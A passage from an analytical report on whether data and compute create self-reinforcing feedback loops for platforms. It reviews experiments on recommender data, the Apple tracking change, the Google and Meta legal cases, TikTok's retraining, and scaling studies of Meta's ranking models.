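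For individual users, the clearest evidence comes from *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen 2021; journal version Peukert, Sen and Claussen 2024), which reports a randomised experiment on the homepage of a large German news site. Its setting is also the closest to a feed among these studies. The experiment ran for more than 20 weeks, from December 2017 to May 2018. On each visit, the site randomly showed either the editors' homepage or a version in which an algorithm filled the fourth slot with one of about 80 articles the editors had selected. The algorithm used the reader's earlier clicks and what other people were currently reading to predict which topic the reader was most likely to click on.

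When the same reader saw both versions, the algorithm's choice got about 4% more clicks than the editors'. The difference depended on how often the reader had visited before. The editors did better with readers who had made three or fewer earlier visits. The algorithm matched them at about five visits and got 18.5% more clicks by 50. Its advantage barely changed after that, even though the most frequent 1% of users had well over a thousand visits.

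These figures imply that the elasticity of clicks with respect to personal data is about 0.07 between five and 50 visits and close to zero above 50. Part of the plateau may come from the algorithm, which chose only among topics and was limited to articles the editors had already put on the page. A larger model choosing from millions of videos might still learn from a user's 500th visit.

Sen told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that data can give a news organisation some advantage, but that it "doesn't seem to be a runaway hit".

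### What other people's data adds

The algorithm's failure with new readers suggests that knowing what everyone else is reading is of little use without personal data. Claussen and colleagues found an exception for people with mainstream tastes. They compared each reader's earlier choice of topics with everyone else's, then looked at the first few visits, when the algorithm still relied on aggregate data. After days with more visitors, its recommendations did better for readers close to the average but essentially no better for readers with unusual tastes.

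For the mainstream group, a 1% larger user base reportedly led to 6.6% more engagement with the recommendations. This can't be a general elasticity, because daily visitors ranged from about 430,000 to 750,000, and over that range an elasticity of 6.6 would produce an almost fortyfold difference in engagement. The number of visitors also depends on the news, and what people want may be easier to guess on a day with one dominant story. The contrast between the two groups of readers is more informative than the size of the effect, because it means new users improve a service mainly for people like themselves.

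*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) used Amazon's records to examine whether the company's sales forecasts improved when it sold more products in a category or had observed each product for longer. Longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns, but more products made almost no difference.

The 2019 version by Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues includes a formula that may explain why. In theory, forecast error shrinks in proportion to

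1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T the number of periods for which each has been on sale. Take an invented category with 10,000 products and 100 weeks of sales. The two terms are 0.01 and 0.1, which add up to 0.11. Four times as many products would reduce the total only to 0.105, but four times as many weeks would reduce it to 0.06. When one kind of data is already plentiful, adding more of it barely helps, and the scarcer kind sets the limit.

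The same logic probably applies to a large social platform, which has hundreds of millions of users but may have little data on a person who joined yesterday or a video posted an hour ago. A popular product can stay on sale for years, while most posts lose their audience within days, so a platform can't wait for a long history of each post and has to predict from the histories of the viewer and the creator.

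The Amazon evidence is not experimental. Bajari and colleagues, as quoted by Claussen and colleagues, warn that their estimate may not be the true causal effect of longer histories.

### Removing personal data altogether

An experiment on the shopping platform Alibaba at first seems to contradict the finding of rapidly diminishing returns. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2021) worked with the company to simulate a legal ban on personalised recommendations for 555,800 randomly chosen customers. These customers clicked, browsed and bought far less than those who still received personalised recommendations. The algorithm also concentrated their recommendations on fewer products.

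*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, a summary by USC's Marshall School of Business, reports that niche merchants lost the most, while large, well-known merchants lost little. A recommender with no data about a customer has to suggest what is popular, which suits a famous brand but not a shop selling, say, left-handed scissors. Browsing and purchases also fell more among customers who were newer to the site. Their first few clicks may have been especially valuable, as in the news experiment, or newcomers may depend more on recommendations because they don't yet know what to search for.

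Removing all personal data measures its total value, which can be very different from the value of adding a little more data, and the feedback loop depends on the latter. In the news experiment, removing a regular reader's whole history would turn an 18.5% advantage over the editors into a disadvantage, but adding another 50 visits would change almost nothing. Alibaba could likewise depend heavily on personal data and still gain little from having 1% more.

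### How quickly data goes stale

A programming error at the German news site allowed Claussen and colleagues to test the value of fresh data. Someone had written the year 2017 into the code that loaded readers' histories, so the algorithm received no new personal data from 1 to 6 January 2018. It continued to use what it had learned up to December. The editors worked as usual and served as an unaffected comparison group.

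During those six days, the algorithm's article got about 11% fewer clicks than the editors' choice, and the algorithm did worse each day the error went unnoticed. The effect was smaller for readers with long histories, so old data partly protected against the error.

The editors also outperformed the algorithm on days with surprising news, such as a turn in Germany's coalition talks or a gold medal at the Winter Olympics. The algorithm had little data on such events, but the editors could judge that people would want to read about them.

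News probably ages faster than most content, but someone's taste in music or cooking videos may last for years. Where data ages as quickly as it does for news, a rival that attracts users today can catch up sooner, because much of the incumbent's archive is already out of date.

### Whether better results attract users

The studies so far concern δ, the effect of data on quality, but the data loop also depends on λ, the effect of quality on activity. Allcott and colleagues are unusual in studying both for the same service. They recruited 2,354 desktop computer users in the United States, nearly all of whom normally used Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension.

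When Allcott and colleagues asked Google users to choose a default search engine, only 1.2% chose Bing. In another group, 58% switched to Bing for two weeks in return for $10. A third of those who switched kept using Bing when they had to choose again without payment, and most of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected. Google had apparently retained some of these users because they had never tried Bing.

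For some of the people who switched, the browser extension made Bing worse by reversing the order of its unpaid results. They rated Bing lower for relevance and overall quality, yet its later market share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower than among those who saw normal results. This estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from zero to a fall of about 9 points. Allcott and colleagues note that Google's internal experiments, which a court described in 2024, similarly suggested that much worse results would cost it little revenue.

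They then combined these estimates in a simulation of the full data loop. A search engine that gained users collected more data, which improved its results and attracted more users, until market shares stabilized. This feedback made other changes in market share only about 1% larger. For example, removing users' inertia and mistaken beliefs raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%, and the data loop then added about 0.1 percentage points. In the loop-gain formula, amplification of 1% corresponds to a data-loop contribution, δλ, of about 0.01.

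In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's market share at 88.9%, unchanged to one decimal place. The data improved Bing's quality only slightly, quality had a small effect on which search engine people chose, and most Google users would never have seen the improvement. When they assumed the strongest response to quality that their experiment allowed, the effects of data grew but remained much smaller than those of inertia and mistaken beliefs.

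The simulation leaves out word of mouth, which could amplify the response over time. It also concerns a search engine, which people use for short tasks and often by default. Someone watching videos can leave at the first dull clip, so λ may well be higher for a feed.

### Why the estimates differ

Klein and colleagues consider access to rivals' data necessary for more competition in search, though probably not sufficient, while Allcott and colleagues expect it to have little effect. Much of this difference comes from the companies they studied. Allcott and colleagues estimate a gain for Bing of about 0.4 percentage points for each doubling of data, and Bing needs just over three doublings to reach the combined total. An engine with a thousandth of that total would need ten, so the same curve implies a gap of about 4 points instead of 1.3. The two studies also measured different outcomes.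 Klein and colleagues asked people to rate the results and did not test whether better results would make anyone switch.

Results also differ because some experiments let the algorithm change and others don't. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed, which isolates the effect of data but excludes any gains from redesigning the system around a larger dataset. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a smaller search engine in China that used the market leader's search suggestions to help generate its own. When the engine removed this source for some users, its algorithm could adapt to what remained. Clicks on suggestions still fell by 4.6%, according to Klein and colleagues. That drop reflects the loss of the leader's algorithm as well as its data, because the suggestions came from both.

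An improving algorithm can make data look more valuable than it is. After accounting for the number of products and the length of each product's history, Bajari and colleagues still found that Amazon's forecasts became more accurate over the years. They attribute this improvement to new models and better technology.

The measured value of extra data also depends on the outcome chosen. By the Amazon formula, forecast error can fall by up to 0.5% for each extra 1% of data, whereas in the search studies clicks rise by a few hundredths of a per cent. Both could be true of one system, because a better forecast changes what a user sees only when it changes the order of the results. Multiplying the 0.5 by a value of λ from an experiment on clicks would overstate the strength of the loop more than tenfold.

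The link between user data and revenue is even less direct. Claussen and colleagues estimated what the news site would earn if an algorithm arranged the whole homepage and clicks rose everywhere by as much as they did in the fourth position. The site would gain 4.5 million clicks a month, worth about $18,000 in advertising, while a data scientist to run the system would cost about $7,200. A site with 47.5 million clicks a month, rather than this site's 120 million, would only break even. The larger site profits mainly because it spreads the same salary over more readers, an economy of scale that requires no advantage in data.

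### A range for the data loop

Several of the studies measured clicks, so their results can be converted into roughly comparable elasticities. The conversions in the table are simple calculations from the published figures.

| Study | What increased | Change in click rate | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Bing's searches, about ninefold | From 23.5% to 24.8% | 0.025, or 0.036 at Bing's current size |
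| He and colleagues | Searches for a query, from 300 to 1,900 | Up about 2 points from roughly 70% | 0.015 |
| Schaefer and Sapi, short user histories | Searches for a keyword, up to about 200-fold | From 25% to 29.8% | 0.03 or more |
| Schaefer and Sapi, long user histories | Searches for a keyword, up to about 200-fold | From 25% to 33% | 0.05 or more |
| Claussen and colleagues, newer readers | One reader's visits, from 5 to 50 | From level with the editors to 18.5% above | 0.07 |
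| Claussen and colleagues, regular readers | One reader's visits beyond 50 | Little change | Near 0 |

The Yahoo figures assume that the search engine began the month with no data on those keywords. It had almost certainly seen many of them before, in which case its data grew by a smaller factor and the elasticity was higher. But these keywords started with poor results, and keywords that started at 50% or 75% improved less. The table omits the Cliqz ratings because a percentage change on a seven-point scale has no clear meaning.

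A reasonable range for δ is therefore near zero to about 0.07, with the higher values for new users and poorly served queries. If λ were 0.5, as in the invented example, the data loop would add at most about 0.035 to the loop gain. If activity rose in proportion to quality (λ = 1), it would add up to 0.07. With δ at 0.04, the data loop could sustain growth by itself only if every 1% improvement in quality brought 25% more activity.

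None of the studies observed that second step, from better predictions to more activity and then to more data. Cliqz changed its data for only one night, and the raters were not choosing which search engine to use. The news site assigned one of two homepages at each visit, so most regular readers saw both, and the experiment could not show whether better recommendations brought people back more often. Allcott and colleagues covered the whole loop, but only in a simulation. To observe the loop directly, a platform would have to give one group of users a better-trained model for months, then train separate models on each group's behaviour to see whether the extra activity improved the next version.

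## When platforms lost data or had to share it

Most of the experiments on user data changed a small part of one service for a limited time, but companies, courts and regulators have intervened on a much larger scale. Apple cut Meta off from one kind of data in 2021, a US court ordered Google to share search records with rivals, TikTok's new American venture agreed to retrain its algorithm, and Meta accepted limits on how long teenagers can use its apps.

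If a platform's loops are strong, breaking one link should do far more damage than the initial loss. A platform that permanently loses 8% of its revenue, and always spends the same share of revenue on ranking compute, will buy less compute, which makes its ranking worse and reduces revenue again. If the elasticity of revenue with respect to ranking compute (ε) is 0.08, as in the invented example, the total loss settles at about 9%. If ε is 0.9, the total loss reaches 57%. A difference that large would be visible in a company's accounts if little else changed and the company let its compute budget fall.

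### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many people refused. Meta had used the "off-site" data from this tracking to learn what people did after seeing an ad. For example, when a shoe shop's website reported a sale, Meta would match the buyer to an ad on Instagram. It used the match to train the models that predict conversions, such as purchases. Without the off-site data, Meta still knew who had clicked on the ad but often not who had bought the shoes.

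Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, told investors in remarks quoted by MacTrast that the change had made ad targeting less accurate and results harder for advertisers to measure. An advertiser that can't see the sales from its ads may cut its budget even if the ads work as well as before, so some of the lost revenue did not come from worse predictions.

Fortune (2022) reported that Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in 2022 because of Apple's iOS privacy changes. That was 8% or 9% of its 2021 ad revenue of about $115 billion. The forecast was rounded, and Meta was in open dispute with Apple. Meta also expected supply-chain problems and inflation to squeeze advertisers' budgets, according to ITPro's *Meta says Apple's iOS privacy changes will cost it $10 billion*.

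An experiment gives a better measure of what off-site data is worth to advertisers. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. It estimates how many extra customers each campaign won when Meta used off-site data to choose the audience, and how much less effective it would be without that data. Results for a single campaign are noisy because most people who see an ad would have behaved the same way without it, so the paper uses deconvolution, a statistical technique that separates real differences between campaigns from chance variation.

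The median advertiser paid $38.16 for each customer who would not have bought without the ad. Losing off-site data would raise the median to $49.93, an increase of 31%. Wernerfelt and colleagues found that the loss would hurt small advertisers disproportionately, and that off-site data brought in more long-term customers per dollar. BFI's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022) shows that two of the four researchers worked at Meta when the first version appeared. Meta stood to benefit from a high figure, although random assignment leaves less room for bias than a forecast does.

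Meta's loss could have been much smaller than the 31% rise in advertisers' costs. An advertiser with a fixed budget pays Meta the same amount and gets fewer customers. One that won't pay more than $38 per customer has to bid about 24% less. Apple's prompt also didn't apply to Android phones, and some iPhone users agreed to tracking. The prompt affected competing advertisers at the same time, which can change everyone's bids in ways that a comparison within individual campaigns doesn't capture.

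Neither figure gives a value for δ, the effect of 1% more data on quality. The experiment removed a whole category of data, as the Alibaba experiment did. Other businesses produce off-site data, so people don't generate more of it by scrolling for longer. Apple's change damaged the link between better prediction and revenue, but Meta kept its records of what people watched, liked and shared in its own apps.

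### Meta's recovery

Meta's ad revenue stopped growing in 2022 and then rose quickly. The figures below come from its annual results.

| Year | Ad revenue | Change in revenue | Change in ad impressions | Change in average price per ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $114 billion | −1% | +18% | −16% |
| 2023 | $132 billion | +16% | +28% | −9% |
| 2024 | $161 billion | +22% | +11% | +10% |
| 2025 | $196 billion | +22% | +12% | +9% |

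Meta's executives have given much of the credit to AI. The company bought many processors, trained bigger ad models and automated more of the campaign setup. These models plausibly learned to predict purchases from weaker clues, such as how long someone looks at a product video, so compute may have replaced some of the lost data.

The revenue figures can't confirm this. Undoing an 8% loss would raise revenue by about 9%, but revenue rose by 73% between 2022 and 2025. Most of that growth must have had other causes, so revenue would have risen sharply whether the new models had replaced all of the lost data or none of it.

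In 2023, the first year of the recovery, Meta's revenue also grew because it showed 28% more ads, though at a lower average price. Some of the additional ads were in Reels, its short-video format, and in countries where advertisers pay less, so the lower price doesn't mean that prediction got worse. Advertisers based in China contributed about five percentage points to Meta's revenue growth that year, as online retailers such as Temu and Shein bought ads to reach customers abroad. These retailers would have wanted new customers whether or not Meta's ranking improved.

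Meta also found ways to keep receiving off-site data, such as letting businesses send purchase records from their own servers. It has since begun to use information from other businesses to personalise feeds and AI replies as well as ads, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*. Meta may therefore have replaced some of the lost data with data from other sources rather than with compute.

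The case is an even weaker test of the money loop, because Meta's capital expenditure rose from about $19 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in 2022 while its ad revenue fell slightly. A company with large profits and cash reserves can keep buying computers through a bad year, so lower revenue doesn't lead to less computing power. Apple's rule also applied to Snapchat, TikTok and other apps that sell ads, so Meta's loss did not automatically give its rivals an advantage.

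A more direct test would repeat the experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues with Meta's current models. If removing off-site data now raised the cost per customer by much less than the original 31%, the new models would have made that data less necessary. If the increase were about the same, the recovery would have come from elsewhere.

### Google's advantage in scale

The US government's case against Google concerns the data loop more directly. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. Google paid more than $20 billion a year for these contracts, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*.

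Each search leaves a record of the query, the results on the page and what the user clicked. Mehta found that Google received about nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that 13 months of its user data equalled more than 17 years of Bing's. He wrote that Google's contracts "deny rivals access to user queries, or scale, needed to effectively compete", which the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) quotes. In passages picked out by AdExchanger, he also traced how default placement led to billions of queries, then to user data and advertising revenue.

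Mehta could decide whether the contracts harmed competition without estimating an elasticity. His findings are consistent with a δ as small as the one Allcott and colleagues estimated for Bing, because even a slight gap in quality could hold back a rival that also lacks default placement.

The contracts make the history hard to interpret. Google had more data partly because it was the default search engine, and it was the default partly because it paid to be. Under those contracts, its market share would have stayed high even if the extra data had not improved quality. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Google argues that people use its search engine because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla chose it for its quality.

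### What Google must share

In its closing slides at the remedies stage, the Justice Department matched its proposals to the links between defaults, searches, data, quality and money. Mehta accepted only some of the proposals. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement, though it must renegotiate the contracts every year.

He did order Google to share data with "qualified competitors", meaning companies that meet the court's conditions for access. They can receive parts of Google's web index (its database of websites) and records of how users interact with search results, but not advertising data. Google must also offer syndication, which lets a competitor buy finished search results and text ads to show on its own service.

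Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, explains that syndication is meant to help competitors in the short term, and the data to help them build their own search engines over the order's six years. A competitor can use syndicated results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and this limit is meant to fall over the five-year licence. Sharma argues that the remedy will work only if Google supplies recent data at prices close to cost and competitors invest heavily in their own systems.

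Google says that sharing search data would endanger users' privacy and discourage competitors from developing their own products. MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that Google also argues syndication would make it harder to detect advertising fraud on other companies' sites. In 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified against the government's broader original proposal. He called it a de facto divestiture of search, saying that rivals could use the data to reverse-engineer Google's technology.

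A competitor with records of what Google showed for each query could train a model to imitate Google's ranking system instead of learning from users' clicks. If the competitor improved a lot, some of the gain might come from copying Google's engineering rather than from the returns to data. The Chinese search experiment by Lei and colleagues had the same problem.

The order could still provide useful evidence because it includes a one-time snapshot of search data. If the feedback loop is weak, the snapshot would improve a competitor's results, but the benefit would fade as the data aged. If the loop is strong enough to tip the market, the better results would attract users, whose clicks would replace the ageing data, and the competitor would keep gaining. Allcott and colleagues' simulation predicts almost no change in Google's share.

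To measure the snapshot's effect, researchers would have to separate it from the effects of everything else in the order. A competitor using syndication gets Google's ranking directly, so its users may be happier for reasons unrelated to its own data. One-year contracts could change people's default search engine. AI is also changing the market. Sharma notes that Apple agreed to build Google's Gemini model into its assistant, Siri, soon after the final judgment of December 2025, and people now take some of their questions to chatbots instead of search engines.

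### The appeal and the delay

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to provide any data. The technical committee overseeing the process had not yet settled licence terms, privacy safeguards or the criteria for qualified competitors, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026).

Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing requirements during its appeal. He refused for now because any sharing was still months away, so Google faced no immediate harm. The government must give the court 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask again. Business Standard reported that the plaintiffs estimated data might become available in the autumn or winter, though Mehta called that "rosy".

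In October, Google told the court that the government's demands went beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. In November, the technical committee advised that generative AI companies could receive syndicated results. According to Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, the committee thought Google could supply the results while blocking "grounding", the use of search results to support a chatbot's answers.

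The government has also appealed parts of the outcome. Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, reports that the appeals court in Washington will hear the case in January 2027. More than two years after the monopoly finding, the remedy has led to arguments about the value of search data but no published measurement of it.

### The European rule

Europe required data sharing earlier. Since March 2024, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms, has required Google to give other search engines access to ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google must anonymise any personal data.

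Google responded by licensing a dataset that covers more than a billion distinct queries. To protect privacy, the dataset includes a query only if at least 30 signed-in users entered it in the previous 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, complained that this threshold removes about 99% of distinct queries. A competitor therefore gets mostly common queries, for which it probably already has enough data, judging by the Cliqz experiment.

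If competitors gain little from the European dataset, the reason could be the threshold rather than low returns to data. A threshold of five users would add many rarer queries, but it would make it easier to work out who had typed them. These rarer queries are the most useful part of the data for a small search engine, but they are also the hardest to anonymise because some contain names, addresses or medical details.

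In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must comply, and planned to complete them within six months. The questions included how much data Google must share, how to anonymise it, what Google may charge, and whether companies that run AI chatbots qualify to receive it. Proceedings of this type don't establish that a company has broken the law, and they carry no fine.

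Choice screens could also explain any change in market share since 2024. The Digital Markets Act made Google show people a choice of search engines on Android phones and in Chrome at about the same time as it had to start sharing data. A search engine that gained European users could have gained them because of the choice screen, better results or both.

### TikTok's American algorithm

TikTok comes closer to a test on an engagement platform. A 2024 US law required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American service or have it banned. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over responsibility for US user data and the recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15%, while ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture agreed to retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud.

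The agreement partly separates the data loop from the compute loop. American viewing data trains the American algorithm, but TikTok's global business still manages advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States. More ad revenue therefore doesn't automatically give the venture more ranking compute.

If the venture trained a model from scratch on American data alone, and American users had supplied a sixth of the original data, the new model would be about 9% worse at an elasticity of 0.05 and about 4% worse at 0.025. The true loss could be smaller, because a viewer in Brazil may provide little information about what someone in Ohio wants to watch. It would be smaller still if the venture started with the existing parameters and continued training on American data, because the model would keep much of what it had learned from users elsewhere. The retraining would then provide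 little evidence about the value of those users' data.

There appears to be no reliable public measure of engagement before and after the retraining. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, found that Americans deleted TikTok about 150% more often in the days after the takeover, while the number of active users stayed roughly the same. But a power failure at a data centre disrupted the service that week, a new privacy policy alarmed some users, and others accused the new owners of political censorship. Any of these could have led people to delete the app even if it predicted their tastes as well as before.

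A useful comparison would need the date the retrained model went live, viewing time from the same source before and after that date, and a group of users whose algorithm had not changed. Canadians might serve as that group, since many of them watch the same videos as Americans. If viewing time fell in the United States but held steady in Canada, the retraining would be a more likely explanation than a seasonal change or a passing trend.

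### Limits on teenagers' time

An agreement between Meta and US state governments restricts user attention, the starting point of both feedback loops. The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied this, but settled in August 2026, during the second week of a trial in California. Fifty-two attorneys general eventually joined the case, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026).

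Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and a further $5.3 billion if TikTok and YouTube accept similar measures and payments. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) puts the maximum slightly lower, at $17 billion, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the court documents add up to $17.2 billion. Even the full $18 billion would average $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 ad revenue, so the payments alone would hardly slow the money loop.

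The limits on use affect teenagers more directly. Users under 18 get two hours a day by default across Facebook and Instagram combined, and Meta must block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. The apps must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes, according to *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Teenagers can choose a feed without personalised ranking.

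The limits also reduce the data Meta collects. A teenager who would otherwise spend three hours a day on the apps would generate a third less data, which would make recommendations about 2% worse if the elasticity is 0.05. Judging by the plateau in the German news experiment, the effect could be close to zero for someone with years of history. Meta would lose far more from showing that teenager an hour less of advertising than from the lost data.

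Meta has six months from the judgment, until late February 2027, to make the changes. Researchers could then compare users just under 18 with those just over 18. This would show how much the whole package reduced activity, but it would be a poor test of the feedback loop. Notifications, like counts and night-time access all change along with the daily limit, some teenagers will give a false age, and parents can remove the main restrictions. The same ranking models may also serve both groups, in which case data from adults would help maintain the quality of teenagers' feeds.

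Teenagers may spend the lost time on other apps. If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept comparable terms, Meta's daily limit changes to 60 minutes on each platform. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes tying Meta's payments to its competitors' decisions as an apparent attempt to soften the competitive damage if they refuse. Until they join, those competitors could gain the attention and data that Meta gives up. A rise in teenagers' use of TikTok would not by itself indicate a data loop, because teenagers who can't open Instagram could switch to TikTok even if its recommendations hadn't improved. In a data loop, the added data would improve those recommendations enough to attract more viewing than the limit had displaced.

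## Scaling studies: what more compute buys a ranking model

The strength of the money loop depends on κ, the improvement in a platform's optimiser when its ranking compute grows by 1%. Most of the evidence comes from scaling studies, in which engineers train a series of models with different amounts of compute, measure how well each one predicts users' behaviour, and fit a curve known as a scaling law. If the curve is steep, more compute makes the predictions much better.

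Several of these studies measure error by normalised entropy, which is the model's average prediction loss divided by the loss from predicting the overall average rate for every user. A score of 1 is no better than predicting the average, and a score of 0.8 means the loss is 20% lower. The same studies count compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication.

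### Lookup tables

For about a decade, large platforms built their recommenders around lookup tables. Each user, video or advertiser had a row of numbers learned during training, and a fairly small neural network combined the relevant rows into a prediction. In *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (Ardalani, Wu and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Meta studied a model of this type. The tables hold more than 90% of the parameters in such recommenders.

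Enlarging an embedding table takes more memory but little extra arithmetic, because a model with a billion rows still looks up only one row for each user. It also adds no data. If someone has clicked on five ads, every number in that person's row has to be set from those five clicks. Facebook's recommendation models nevertheless grew 20-fold in parameters between 2019 and 2021, while their training sets grew 2.4-fold.

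Ardalani and colleagues varied the size of the tables and networks and trained the models on 5 million to 5.12 billion examples. At the scale Meta used in production, extra parameters made almost no difference. Extra compute still helped, but mainly when used to train on more examples. With the same compute, a smaller model trained on more data did better than a larger one trained on less.

They fitted the results with the formula

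error = αC^(−β) + γ

where C is compute, β is the exponent that sets how quickly error falls, and γ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent was between 0.12 and 0.15. On a scale where the lowest error in any of the experiments is 1, γ was 0.98, so even infinite compute would have reduced the error by only another 2%. Ardalani and colleagues concluded that Meta should rely on more data until someone found a better architecture.

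### User histories as sequences

Another team at Meta described such an architecture two years later. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a recommender processes a person's history much as a language model processes a sentence. Suppose someone likes a football clip, skips a recipe and shares a song. The model receives these events in order:

football clip, like, recipe, skip, song, share

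To rank a new video, the system adds it to the end of the sequence and the model predicts the action that will follow. A related model finds candidates for ranking by predicting the next item the user would respond well to.

Older recommenders relied on thousands of hand-designed inputs, such as the share of football clips a user had clicked on. Zhai and colleagues left out these running statistics because a large enough model can work them out from the sequence. Facts that change slowly, such as which creators a person follows, enter the sequence only when they change. When the team removed the same hand-designed inputs from an older model, its error rose.

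The new network, called HSTU, also reduced the compute needed to use long histories. An older system treated each post it had shown as a separate training example, so a model that used the whole history would have had to reprocess that history for every post. HSTU makes predictions at many points in a single pass, which cuts the compute needed by a factor roughly proportional to the history's length. Extra compute could then go toward finding connections between thousands of past events, which a larger lookup table doesn't do.

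The older models stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while the new ones kept improving up to 1.5 trillion. With little compute, the older models could still be better because of their hand-made inputs. For ranking, Zhai and colleagues fitted the curve

normalised entropy = 0.549 − 0.0053 ln C

where C is training compute in petaFLOPs (quadrillions of operations) per day. In live tests, the new ranking model raised the main measure of engagement by 12.4% and the main measure of consumption by 4.4%. It was competing with a production model that hundreds of people had refined over several years. The test compared two architectures as well as two levels of compute, so it can't show how much of the gain came from compute alone.

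### Large models that work in the background

A feed has to load quickly, which limits how much of this compute a platform can use. Meta's ad-ranking model handles trillions of requests a day and can process only about 400 events from each type of user history in the time available. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta got around this limit by splitting the work between two models.

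The larger model runs in the background, usually after the user buys something or completes another conversion. It compresses the user's long history into 2,048 numbers, which the system stores. When the user next opens the app, a smaller model retrieves these numbers and combines them with the user's recent activity and the details of each candidate ad. The larger model uses more than 45 times as much compute on the user's history as the smaller one does, yet Xiong and colleagues measured no slowdown even among the slowest 1% of requests.

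About half of the improvement in the background model is lost before it reaches the final ranking model. One upgrade reduced the background model's error by 0.14% but the ranking model's by only 0.07%. The background model runs without information about which ads the user will see, so it has to produce a general summary, which may be out of date by the time the user returns.

The benefit of compute also depended on how the engineers used it and on the model's inputs. A wide network with only two layers used 3.6 times as much compute as a more balanced one, but reduced error by 0.08%, compared with 0.14% for the balanced network. Going from one layer to four reduced error by 0.07 percentage points when the model received only an identification number for each item, and by 0.12 percentage points when it also received information about the item's content.

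Xiong and colleagues fitted a straight line to error against the logarithm of compute. If their slopes are percentages, which fits their other results, ten times as much compute reduces the background model's error by about 0.1% and the final model's by about half that. At that rate, 45 times as much compute would improve the final model by about 0.08%. The deployed system improved it by 0.25%, so much of the gain probably came from the new design and its inputs.

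In August 2026, Meta wrote that this scaling law "shows no signs of saturation". Costs can still rise steeply. On a logarithmic curve, increasing compute spending from $1 million to $10 million brings the same improvement as increasing it from $10 million to $100 million, but the second increase costs ten times as much.

### GEM and its students

The same design is now part of GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), which Meta trains on thousands of GPUs, the processors used for most AI work. Meta uses GEM mainly to help train hundreds of smaller models, which choose ads for particular parts of Facebook and Instagram. Meta says these models can use what GEM has learned without needing as much computation. Running GEM itself for every candidate ad would presumably be too slow and expensive.

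One teaching method is distillation, in which a small model trains on a large model's predictions as well as on what users did. If a user ignores an ad for a tent and another for a lawnmower, the log records the same outcome for both. GEM might estimate a 4% chance of a purchase for the tent and 0.1% for the lawnmower, which gives the smaller model much more to learn from. Smaller models can also reuse some of GEM's parameters, or take its summaries of users and ads as inputs.

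GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a smaller model trains on them, so Meta adds a component that corrects them using the latest outcomes. The company claims that its methods transfer knowledge twice as effectively as standard distillation, but it hasn't published how much of GEM's improvement reaches the smaller models.

In the same 2025 account, Meta reported that a new architecture had doubled the benefit of adding a given amount of data and compute. It also reported a 23-fold increase in effective training compute, from using 16 times as many GPUs at 1.43 times the previous utilisation. Utilisation here means the arithmetic the model needs as a share of the processors' theoretical maximum.

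Meta later reported that GEM's training FLOPs had risen fourfold in 12 months, while utilisation had doubled to 20–25%. Better utilisation accounts for a factor of two, so the other factor of two must have come from more processors, faster processors or longer training. Only the latter belongs to the money loop, because it required more spending on hardware.

Even after the improvement, at least three-quarters of the processors' theoretical capacity goes unused. User histories range from hundreds of events to tens of thousands, and padding the short ones to a common length would waste up to half of the compute. Without padding, the busiest GPU has about 15% more work than the average, and the others have to wait for it to finish. Meta reduced the waiting by pairing batches of long histories with batches of short ones.

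### Serving a large model directly

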